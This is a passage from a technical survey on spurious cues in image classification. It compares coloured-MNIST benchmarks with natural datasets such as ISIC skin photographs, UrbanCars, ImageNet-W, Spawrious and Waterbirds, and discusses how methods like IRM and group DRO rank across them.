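8. Report the loss as well as the accuracy, since a method can rely more on colour without changing its answers.
9. Repeat the search as well as the training, and calculate in advance how many runs the expected difference requires.
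10. Run the comparison again with about 10% label noise and with a second type of network. A method that wins only at 25% noise may depend on that choice.

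## Judging how a planted colour differs from cues in natural images

Even a fair comparison on coloured digits only shows how training methods handle a planted colour. Critics object that such a colour has little in common with the cues in photographs. They point out that there is only one cue, which the experimenter knows in advance, and that it hardly overlaps with the digit's shape. The colour also matches the label almost perfectly in training, then the relationship reverses at test time, and the label noise is artificial. One medical dataset helps to judge these objections because it contains a colour cue that nobody planted as a test.

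### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

The ISIC archive is a public collection of skin lesion photographs. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 photographs of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones from the archive. An elliptical coloured patch, used for colour calibration, is visible near the lesion in 46% of the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones. In this dataset, a patch therefore always indicates a benign lesion, although it has nothing to do with the disease.

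Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network on these photographs and then edited the test images. They used a second network to replace the patches in benign photographs with artificial skin, and they copied patches into malignant photographs. The classifier relied partly on the patches, and it classified significantly more malignant lesions as benign after a patch was added. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the malignant photographs had no patches in either the training set or the test set. In a clinic, however, a doctor may photograph a lesion next to a patch before anyone knows the diagnosis.

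### The experimenter knows the cue

Anyone who knows that colour is the problem can remove it by converting the digits to grayscale, but spurious cues in photographs of skin are harder to remove. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) notes that rulers, surgical marks and other artefacts can become such cues, and that nobody may know all of them in advance.

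Removing a known cue from photographs takes work. Nauta and colleagues needed an outline of every patch. They also had to widen the outlines, because leftover coloured pixels could have led the second network to restore the patch instead of replacing it with skin.

Coloured digits can still test whether a method copes with a cue that nobody has pointed out to it. The grayscale score then serves as a yardstick. But the method's design must not depend on knowing what the cue is like, and this condition is easy to break. The method of Le and colleagues is an example:

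1. It trains a network by ERM and sorts the training images into groups according to the features the network has learned.
2. In each group, it treats the images with the rarer label as conflicting with the spurious cue.
3. It makes one training environment from these images alone, and another by adding an equal number of images with the common label.

IRM reached 68.0% with these environments, close to the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for environments with known links. The method worked because ERM had learned the colours. With an average training link of 85%, the groups were 99.99% pure by colour. If ERM had learned the shapes instead, the rarer labels in each group would mostly be label noise, and balancing the groups would teach the network to ignore shape. So the method assumes that ERM relies on the wrong cue, and two-colour MNIST is designed to guarantee that it does.

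### Colour hardly overlaps with shape

In two-colour MNIST, colour only determines which of two channels contains the digit, so a network can read the colour by checking which channel is empty, without recognising any pattern. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) call this setting overly simplistic in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* and compare it to working with symbols instead of images.

Simplicity alone does not make a cue unrealistic, though. Teney and colleagues argue that the more complex a task is, the more likely its data are to contain a spurious pattern that is simpler than the right one. A coloured patch, for example, is easier to recognise than a melanoma. Coloured digits do not test whether a method can find useful features that are hard to extract.

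Teney and colleagues test this with grayscale collages of four blocks. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, the second a 0 or 1 from SVHN's photographs of house numbers, the third a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and the fourth a small photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In training, all four blocks indicate the same class, and there is no label noise. Each of the four test sets keeps one block informative and fills the other three at random.

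| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| ERM, best of 32 networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Diverse training, best of 96 networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 networks trained by ERM used the MNIST digit and ignored the other blocks. A follow-up, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), found that such a network uses only a few pixels of the digit. The first row shows that the other blocks are harder but still quite useful.

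The diverse training in the last row is Teney and colleagues' own method. It trains many networks together and minimizes

Σᵢ Rᵢ + λ · Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(xₖ) · ∇gⱼ(xₖ)

Rᵢ is the training error of network i, and ∇gᵢ(xₖ) lists how much the network's score for the predicted class changes with each pixel of training image k. The second term is large when two networks respond to the same pixels in the same way, so training pushes them towards different parts of the collage. The table gives the best network for each test set separately, but someone without test images would still have to choose among the 96 networks.

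The blocks in a collage always occupy the same places, so cropping separates the cues at least as cleanly as adding the two channels removes colour from a digit. Collages make the features harder to extract, but they do not test whether a method can separate two cues that occupy the same pixels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) also points out that the original 16-by-16-pixel collages lose much of the visual detail, and uses a 32-by-32 version instead.

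### The link is nearly total and then reverses

Natural cues probably rarely change as much as the colour in two-colour MNIST. In the skin photographs, every lesion with a patch is benign, which shows that a cue can be completely linked to a label. The link holds in only one direction, however, because about 80% of the lesions without a patch are also benign.

The bias measure B of Li and Vasconcelos runs from 0 to 1. It is about 0.19 for the patches, based on the counts of Nauta and colleagues. It is 0.39 for the pooled training data of two-colour MNIST and about 0.97 or more for the training sets of Bahng and colleagues. So a natural cue can affect diagnoses even though it predicts the label much less well overall than a planted colour does. A benchmark builder could imitate the patches by colouring about half the training digits of one class blue, leaving all other training digits gray,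 and adding blue to the other class at test time.

A complete reversal is best treated as a stress test. If the ERM networks of Arjovsky and colleagues follow colour on 89% of the images, as estimated earlier, switching from the training link to random colours would lower their accuracy by about 31 points, less than half of the 67 lost to the reversal. Reporting accuracy on random colours as well gives readers a more realistic idea of the drop in accuracy.

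### The label noise is artificial

Unlike natural datasets, two-colour MNIST has a quarter of its labels flipped at random. Colour even helps to predict which of those labels are wrong, whereas the grass behind a cow is unlikely to help much in predicting labelling mistakes.

The label noise makes more sense as a substitute for ambiguous images. A lesion's appearance does not always reveal the diagnosis, which may come from a laboratory. If a clinic's use of patches depends on the diagnosis, a patch carries information that the visible lesion lacks, just as colour carries information about the flipped labels. Teney and colleagues similarly argue that outlines in bird photographs are often ambiguous, so a network that ignores blue backgrounds may be less accurate on ordinary photographs than one that uses them.

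Random label flips still differ from real ambiguity, because they affect clear digits as often as unclear ones. A network trained on ambiguous photographs could learn which ones to classify with less confidence, but in two-colour MNIST nothing in a digit's shape indicates whether its label is wrong.

### There is only one cue

When a method suppresses colour in a coloured digit, the network has little choice but to use the shape. In a photograph it might turn to another spurious cue instead. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested this with seven cues at once. Their Biased MNIST, a different dataset from the one by Bahng and colleagues, places a digit in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid. The cues are:

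- the digit's colour and its position in the grid
- the background colour
- the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells
- the type and colour of a texture.

Each cue takes its usual value for the digit with probability 0.7 in training and 0.1 at test. In training, one cue alone predicts the label only moderately well, but all of them together predict it almost as well as the digit itself. If the cues vary independently, choosing the digit that most of them indicate is right about 98% of the time in training.

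Shrestha and colleagues compared ERM with seven other methods on these images and on celebrity photographs, where hair colour is the label and gender is the only planned cue. The table shows some of their results. "Learning from Failure" trains an extra network to rely heavily on easy cues and gives more weight to images on which that network performs poorly.

| Method | Needs cue labels | Celebrity photographs | Biased MNIST |
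|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| More weight for rare groups | yes | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | yes | 79.2% | 40.6% |
| IRM | yes | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 77.8% | 56.6% |

For Biased MNIST, the methods that need cue labels received them for one cue at a time, and the scores are averages over the seven choices of cue. Group DRO gained 8 points on the photographs but lost 15 on Biased MNIST. For every cue except position, the networks relied more on the cue when they were trained without labels for it.

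Even with labels for all seven cues, every method that uses the labels scored below ERM. Seven labelled cues give up to 100 million combinations of digit and cue values, so nearly all groups are empty. Part of the gap may therefore come from the number of groups rather than the number of cues. A single labelled cue already creates 100 groups, compared with four in the celebrity photographs.

The type of network also affects which cues matter. The convolutional networks hardly used position at first, with accuracy gaps of 2 to 9 points between usual and unusual positions. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that give the network each pixel's position, the gaps grew to between 11 and 26 points.

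### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

A network's behaviour is easier to follow when the images contain fewer cues. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars by pasting a photographed car onto a background and placing another object beside it. The network must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of the cars of each type have a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues vary independently within each type, so both fail to match the car in only 0.25% of the training images.

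The table gives accuracy on images with the same mix of cues as the training data, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues are unusual for the car.

| Method | Cue labels in training | Training mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
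| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With ERM, the drop in accuracy when both the background and the object are unusual is far larger than the sum of the drops when only one is unusual. When only the background is wrong, the object and the car still indicate the right answer. Testing one cue at a time would therefore underestimate how much the network relies on the two together.

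Training a model using group DRO with background labels makes it rely less on the background but more on the object, and using object labels has the opposite effect. This is strong evidence that reducing reliance on one cue can increase reliance on another. But group DRO still did better than ERM when both cues were unusual.

Methods that infer the cue labels have a related problem with timing. JTT trains a network briefly and then trains another with more weight on the images that the first got wrong. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, the predictions of a network trained with ERM matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When JTT used the network from the first pass, its accuracy fell by 8.1 points on unusual backgrounds and 13.3 on unusual objects. With the network from the second pass, the drops were 23.3 and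 5.3 points. Two-colour MNIST cannot reveal this dependence on timing, because it has only one spurious cue.

Last Layer Ensemble, the method proposed by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, did best overall. It trains several final layers on a shared network, each on images altered in a different way, such as by swapping backgrounds. At test time, another classifier estimates which alteration an image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The method needs no cue labels, but its users have to know which kinds of cue to alter.

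The same researchers also found an unplanned cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation ones do. The researchers made a test set, ImageNet-W, by putting a transparent watermark on every validation image. On it, the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Researchers had used ImageNet for years before anyone reported this cue, which supports the objection that a planted colour is unusually easy to identify.

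ImageNet-W gives weaker evidence than UrbanCars that suppressing one cue strengthens another. For example, training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class rose from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that increase is three photographs. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark grew by only half a point, from 25.4 to 25.9.

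The watermark also affected CLIP, which learns from images and captions on the web and can classify photographs without training on ImageNet. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points when the watermark was present. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of the web collections used to train such models. A colour planted in a training set can affect only models trained on that set, so it cannot test for cues that a model has already learned elsewhere.

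### Several kinds of shift at once

The problem of several spurious cues is different from the problem of several kinds of distribution shift. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, studied the second. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, which took more than 100,000 models. They combined three kinds of shift:

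- a spurious correlation, such as a link between colour and shape with 1% exceptions
- a shortage, where some values of a property are rare in training
- unseen values, such as a background colour that occurs only at test.

Combining shifts generally lowered accuracy. But when a spurious correlation was already present, adding either of the other two shifts made almost no difference, and the correlation alone lowered accuracy more than the other two together. This result gives some support for testing a spurious cue by itself, though it may partly be a floor effect. Some of the images show three shapes in three colours, equally mixed at test. A network that follows colour on these images is right only a third of the time, and an unfamiliar background can hardly lower its accuracy further.

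Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that help with one kind of shift tend to help with others. This does not contradict the UrbanCars results, because Jeon and colleagues gave each property its own kind of shift instead of planting several spurious correlations at once.

### Generated photographs with shared backgrounds

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* to combine realistic images with control over the cue. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of landscape, with prompts that varied the fur, pose, location and time of day. A second model then captioned each picture, and the team kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog". This removes pictures without a dog, but the word "dog" in a caption does not confirm the breed.

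In the one-to-one version, each breed appears in its own landscape in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a landscape that all four breeds share. In the test images, each breed appears only in a landscape that belonged to another breed or, in some versions, to no breed.

In the group version, two breeds share two landscapes, and the other two breeds share two others. In training, the landscape therefore identifies the pair of breeds but not the breed itself. A network could use the landscape to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose within it. It would then classify every training image correctly but get every test image wrong, because the pairs exchange landscapes at test. Coloured digits with one colour per class cannot produce this combined reliance on a valid cue and a spurious one.

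Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned 50-layer ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and chose hyperparameters using images from the training environments. The scores are for the hard setting of each version, along with the average over all six settings.

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Groups, hard | Average of six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
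| IRM | 74.9% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 68.0% | 77.5% |

CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the averages and correlations of the features. All methods scored 98% to 99% on images with the same link as in training. The methods differ clearly here, unlike on two-colour MNIST, where every method scored near 10% when models were selected using training images. One likely reason is that the labels are not deliberately noisy, so a network that recognises the breeds can also score highly on the training images.

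The comparison may be slightly unfair to ERM, because Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels according to ERM's performance. The ranking also depends on the network. The method MMD-AAE had the best average with an 18-layer ResNet, 71.9%, but averaged only 70.2% with 50 layers. The objection about reversal also applies to Spawrious, because the link in the group version holds without exception in training and is completely reversed at test.

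### Whether it matters that the images are artificial

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, argue that the type of shift does not depend on whether a dataset is real or artificial. They took celebrity photographs, with beards as the label and hats as the cue, and grouped them into environments with the same link strengths between cue and label as two-colour MNIST. They compared both datasets with two others in which the picture style changes, for example from photographs to cartoons. The table gives averages over the test environments when only the final layer of CLIP is trained on each dataset.

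| Dataset | What changes at test | ERM, 50-layer ResNet | CLIP, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour MNIST | colour link | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Celebrity photographs | hat link | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| PACS | style | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Office-Home | style | 66.5% | 88.3% |

CLIP's extensive pretraining helped greatly with new styles but hardly at all when the link between cue and label changed. In this respect, the results for photographs of faces resembled those for the coloured digits rather than those for the other pictures. Li, Wu and colleagues propose pairing images that share the cue but have different labels. In the environment where the link was reversed, this method raised accuracy from 10.0% to 69.7% on digits and from 16.8% to 61.0% on faces.

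These results support the argument that the type of shift matters more than the origin of the images. They are weaker evidence of how often such shifts occur, because the researchers set the strength of the hat link themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues reply that such evidence is hard to see in research datasets because people often select images in a biased way, then shuffle the data before splitting it, which gives the training and test sets the same bias. The skin photographs fit this description. Someone building a benchmark from natural images can look for hidden links by holding out whole hospitals, cameras or time periods instead of a random selection.

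## Checking whether results carry over to natural images

If coloured digits and photographs both measure how well training methods cope with spurious cues, they should rank the methods in a similar order. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published scores and found that benchmarks often disagree, even when they all use natural images. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds. It was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of animals, plants and objects in settings such as grass or rock. Both benchmarks were hard enough to separate the methods, with standard deviations in worst-group accuracy across methods of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

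### Three requirements and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark for spurious cues should meet three requirements:

1. Ordinary training (ERM) fails on it, so that accuracy differs between groups, the combinations of class and cue.
2. Different training methods get different worst-group accuracies.
3. It agrees with benchmarks that pose a similar problem and disagrees with those that pose a different one.

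Checking the last requirement takes a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once by ERM and once with each training image weighted by N/N_g, where N is the number of training images and N_g the number in that image's group. The weights make every group count equally, so the cue no longer helps. They then calculate

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

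where X and Y are the images and labels of the worst group in the test set, M_RW is the reweighted network and M_ERM the ordinary one. A high K means that the spurious cue makes the task much harder for that group. A K near zero means that the group is hard for other reasons, or not hard at all.

K depends on the network as well as the data, unlike Li and Vasconcelos's bias measure B. If a network sees only grayscale images, it cannot use colour to predict the label, but B stays the same. When Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds, K rose as they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Kuzushiji characters are harder to read than MNIST digits, so they should likewise give a higher K under the same colour rule.

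### What the figures for coloured digits mean

| Measure | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.80 | 1.32 | difficulty due to the spurious cue |
| ERM failure | 35.68 | 12.65 | standard deviation of ERM's accuracy between groups, in points |
| Discriminative power | 22.45 | 5.31 | standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between methods, in points |
| Convergent validity | 0.24 | 0.41 | fall in agreement with other benchmarks per unit of difference in K |

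The logarithm in K is probably natural and averaged over images. If so, a K of 0.80 means that the reweighted network typically gives the correct label about 2.2 times the probability that the ERM network gives it. For Waterbirds, the factor is about 3.7.

It may seem odd that the digits have the lower K when ERM fails so much more visibly on them. Label noise is a likely reason. Take an image from the original two-colour recipe whose colour conflicts with its label. The best predictor on the pooled training data gives the correct label a probability of about 35% if the shape agrees with the label and 5.6% if it does not. The best reweighted predictor ignores colour and gives 75% and 25%. Since shape agrees with the label three quarters of the time,

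K ≈ 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.35) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.056) ≈ 0.95

which is not far from the measured value. Even a predictor that ignores colour must remain unsure about every label, and this holds K down.

If the two groups with matching colours share one accuracy and the two with conflicting colours share another, ERM's standard deviation of 35.68 corresponds to an accuracy gap of about 62 or 71 points, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation.

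The high discriminative power needs careful interpretation. Bell and colleagues, who tested 22 methods, point out that a few outliers can influence a standard deviation. Three of the better methods scored 70.83%, 70.99% and 71.09% on coloured MNIST. If the labels have the original 25% noise, all three are within about four points of the 75% ceiling. Coloured digits therefore separate methods that work from methods that fail well, but they are of little use for ranking the methods that work.

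To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues correlate the scores of all methods on two benchmarks and check how quickly the correlation falls as the difference in K grows. Coloured MNIST passes, but less convincingly than Waterbirds. The comparison probably favours Waterbirds slightly, because the other benchmarks include Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds that they made with urban and rural backgrounds. Citybirds has the same K and the same birds, so scores on the two are likely to correlate.

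### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best there. They tried this on eight datasets and compared it with choosing group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, or ReSample (which shows images from rare groups more often), which had the best average over the valid ones. The method chosen from the closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets.

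One of the failures was on MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the cue. Its nearest valid benchmark was coloured MNIST, which led the recipe to select LISA, a method that trains on blends of pairs of images. LISA's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 72.31%, compared with 75.90% for group DRO and 80.00% for ReSample. This was the only case where the recipe relied on coloured digits, and they led to the worst of the three recommendations. The match was not close either, since MetaShift has a K of only 0.18.

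The wins on other datasets were at most about a percentage point. Averaged over all eight, the recipe gives 71.8%, ReSample 72.3% and group DRO 71.5%. These differences mean little, but they give no reason to prefer the nearest benchmark to a good average over several valid ones. The recipe also needs cue labels to calculate K, and K values can't be compared across different kinds of network.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

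Benchmarks may also disagree because they change different things at test time. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change. In a correlation shift, the same features occur in training and test but their link to the label differs, as when the link between colour and digit is reversed. In a diversity shift, some features occur in only one of the two, as when test digits have colours not seen in training.

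Write p for the training distribution, p′ for the test distribution and z for the features that do not determine the label. Let S be the values of z that occur in only one of the distributions, and T those that occur in both. The two measures are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − p′(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · p′(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − p′(y | z)| dz

and both run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that hardly ever appear. For two-colour digits with one training environment, red and green are equally common in training and test, so D_cor is simply the difference between the two colour-flip probabilities.

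For photographs nobody knows z, so Ye, Li and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images and estimate both measures from the features it learns. They checked the procedure on coloured digits, with a flip probability of 0.1 in training:

| Flip probability at test | Correlation shift, calculated | Correlation shift, estimated | Diversity shift, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
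| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, digits turned blue | – | 0.00 | 0.93 |

The estimates are somewhat low for large shifts, but they separate the two kinds of shift cleanly. The distinction is still in use. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the cue and the label.

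Ye, Li and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods on seven datasets. Correlation shift dominates in coloured MNIST, celebrity photographs and NICO (images of animals and vehicles in different contexts). Diversity shift dominates in the other four, which are PACS and Office-Home (both vary the picture style), the wildlife camera images of Beery and colleagues, and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals). The table gives the accuracy of six methods. RSC suppresses the features a network currently relies on most.

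| Method | Coloured MNIST | Celebrities | NICO | PACS | Office-Home | Wildlife | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 94.7% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 63.0% | 42.0% | 95.0% |
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | 81.8% | 63.5% | 40.7% | 94.1% |
| MMD | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | 81.7% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 94.9% |
| Group DRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | 80.4% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 95.2% |
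| RSC | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | 82.8% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 94.9% |

No method beat ERM on both the diversity-shift and the correlation-shift datasets. Ye, Li and colleagues give a method one point for each dataset on which it scores above ERM's margin of error and subtract one for each on which it scores below that margin. RSC and MMD do better than ERM under diversity shift but worse under correlation shift, while VREx and group DRO do the reverse.

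This crossing pattern is weaker than it sounds. VREx and group DRO score positively under correlation shift only because of coloured MNIST, since they stay within ERM's margin on the celebrity photographs and NICO. MMD comes out ahead under diversity shift, even though its average there is 0.8 points below ERM's, because the counting rule gives a 0.2-point lead on PACS the same weight as a 4.3-point loss on the wildlife photographs.

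Over the three correlation-shift datasets, IRM averages 73.0% and ERM 63.1%. Without the digits, IRM trails ERM by 0.3 points on average. IRM's 30-point gain on the digits therefore did not carry over to the other two datasets, even though they have the same kind of shift. Ye, Li and colleagues selected models on test-like images for both the digits and the celebrity images, so a different selection rule does not explain the contrast between those two.

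IRM also does not help when the style changes. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which keeps the pretrained layers fixed, IRM and ERM both average 62.2% on PACS, and their averages differ by at most 0.4 points on two similar datasets. Coloured digits test a different kind of shift, so success on them gives no reason to expect IRM to help on these datasets.

Whether a style is new to a network also depends on what the network was trained on. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that training sets collected from the web cover so many styles that they may contaminate tests of generalisation to new ones. For example, CLIP's 98.4% on PACS may partly reflect cartoons and sketches among its training images.

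### Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy after a shift

Studies comparing many models have usually found that those with higher accuracy before a shift in the data also have higher accuracy after it, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If this held for all natural images, a developer could choose the model with the highest accuracy on data like the training data, and coloured digits would be an artificial exception.

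Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that some models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had lower accuracy on shifted data in natural datasets. This occurred on Camelyon17 and on four of five other real datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because those studies examined a biased selection of models.

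On two-colour MNIST, the line relating accuracy on familiar colours to accuracy on reversed colours can rise or fall, depending on which networks are compared. If all the networks recognise shapes perfectly but follow colour on different shares of the images, accuracy on reversed colours falls by 6.5 points for each point gained on familiar colours. If they all follow colour equally often and differ only in how well they recognise shapes, both accuracies rise by the same amount. A collection of ERM networks of this second kind would show a rising line and hide their reliance on colour.

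A study meant to show the relation on coloured digits should therefore include networks that rely on colour to different degrees, obtained for instance by varying the IRM penalty or the learning rate. Teney, Lin and colleagues also warn against choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data alone. DomainBed's results on reversed colours are an extreme example of what can happen when models are chosen that way.

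### How label noise turns the relation round

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, reversed the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data by adding label noise. They trained three-layer networks on two-class coloured digits until the training error was zero, then tested them on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise, networks that did better on familiar data also did better on the shifted data, but with more noise they did worse.

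Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to memorization. A network that has to fit wrong labels picks up irrelevant details that happen to distinguish those images, and the details mislead it when the data change. For a linear classifier they prove a lower limit on the damage. Let n be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, τ and M the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ the average strength with which the shift pushes against those weights, σ the random variation of the shift, and C the largest score the classifier gives to a positive example. Under certain conditions, the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with a probability of at least

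1 − exp( −n · (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²) )

With invented values of τ = 0.5, C = 5 and all other parameters set to 1, the limit is about 46% for 20 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% for 100. In the linear simulations, more training data made the problem worse, because at a fixed noise rate a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize.

The result for coloured digits has a simpler explanation that doesn't require memorization. At 25% label noise, relying on colour raises accuracy on familiar colours and lowers it on reversed ones. At 5% noise, it lowers both. The line relating the two accuracies should therefore change direction near 15% noise, where shape and colour predict the training labels equally well.

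The evidence for memorization is stronger on satellite photographs. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks to recognise 30 kinds of object in images where the region was linked to the label, and gave half the images noisy labels. Networks that fitted every noisy label showed a falling line. The line rose for networks that did not fit them all, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size, and for networks that fitted correct labels perfectly. A benchmark builder could run the same comparison on coloured digits by saving networks before and after they begin to memorize, at noise levels above and below 15%.

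These results make the 25% label noise in two-colour MNIST look less arbitrary, since noisy labels are common in large natural datasets. They also mean that changing the noise changes how the two accuracies are related, and therefore the effect of choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar colours.

### Benchmarks on which both accuracies rise

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that if spurious cues do harm after a shift, models that exploit them should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data. If models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line, the benchmark may contain no harmful change in the cue. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears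 when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined show the pattern, so they consider those datasets misspecified for testing spurious cues.

This could explain why ERM is so hard to beat in DomainBed. If most of its datasets do not penalize the use of spurious cues, avoiding them does not improve a method's score. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of what such datasets can miss. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after the diagnosis, but the patients who most need a correct answer are those without a tube.

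Whether reversed colours are a harmful change depends partly on the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) adds a training environment to two-colour MNIST and keeps the hardest test, in which 90% of the colours are reversed. When colour matches the label 70% of the time in the added environment, the worst test accuracy remains far below the typical test accuracy. When 80% of the colours in the added environment are reversed, most of that gap disappears, even though the test is unchanged, because the network has now been trained on reversed colours.

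However, a rising line does not prove that a benchmark is misspecified. In ten-colour MNIST with correct labels and 1% bias-conflicting images, a network that follows shape can score 100% on both familiar and random colours, while one that follows colour scores 99% on familiar colours and 10% on random ones. Both accuracies fall as reliance on colour grows, so networks that rely on colour to different degrees form a rising line, even though the one that follows colour scores 90 points lower on random colours than the one that follows shape. The builder should therefore check how much accuracy ERM loses as well as the direction of the line.

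Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages conceal the harm from spurious cues, so the rising lines often seen in natural datasets don't show that such harm is rare in practice. They search a test set for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse, and find coherent ones in widely used benchmarks, sometimes covering more than half of the test images.

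A coloured-digit example shows that this can happen. Suppose colour matches 85% of the labels in training and 80% at test, with 25% label noise. A network that switches from using only shape to using only colour improves from 75% to 85% accuracy on the training images and from 75% to 80% on the test images. But its accuracy falls from 75% to zero on the fifth of the test images where colour conflicts with the label. The switch raises average test accuracy as long as colour matches more than 75% of the test labels.

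Among thousands of photographs, some subset will show a falling line by chance. A subset found by searching is therefore convincing only if it shows the same pattern in models not used in the search. Coloured digits avoid this problem because the builder knows in advance which images conflict.

Accuracy on natural images can also drop for reasons other than a spurious cue. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any of the links they could think of between its interpretable properties, and accuracy still fell after the shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used 29 datasets to test ten algorithms that predict the size of such drops, and found that they worked on artificially corrupted images but performed poorly under natural shifts.

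### One method on digits, faces, birds and tissue

Comparing the gains of a single method across datasets avoids some of the trouble with rankings. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, tested their method, SITAR, on coloured digits and several kinds of natural image. It works in three steps:

1. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers z_j, under a penalty that encourages it to store independent properties in separate numbers.
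2. The method measures v_j, the strength of the correlation between each number and the label.
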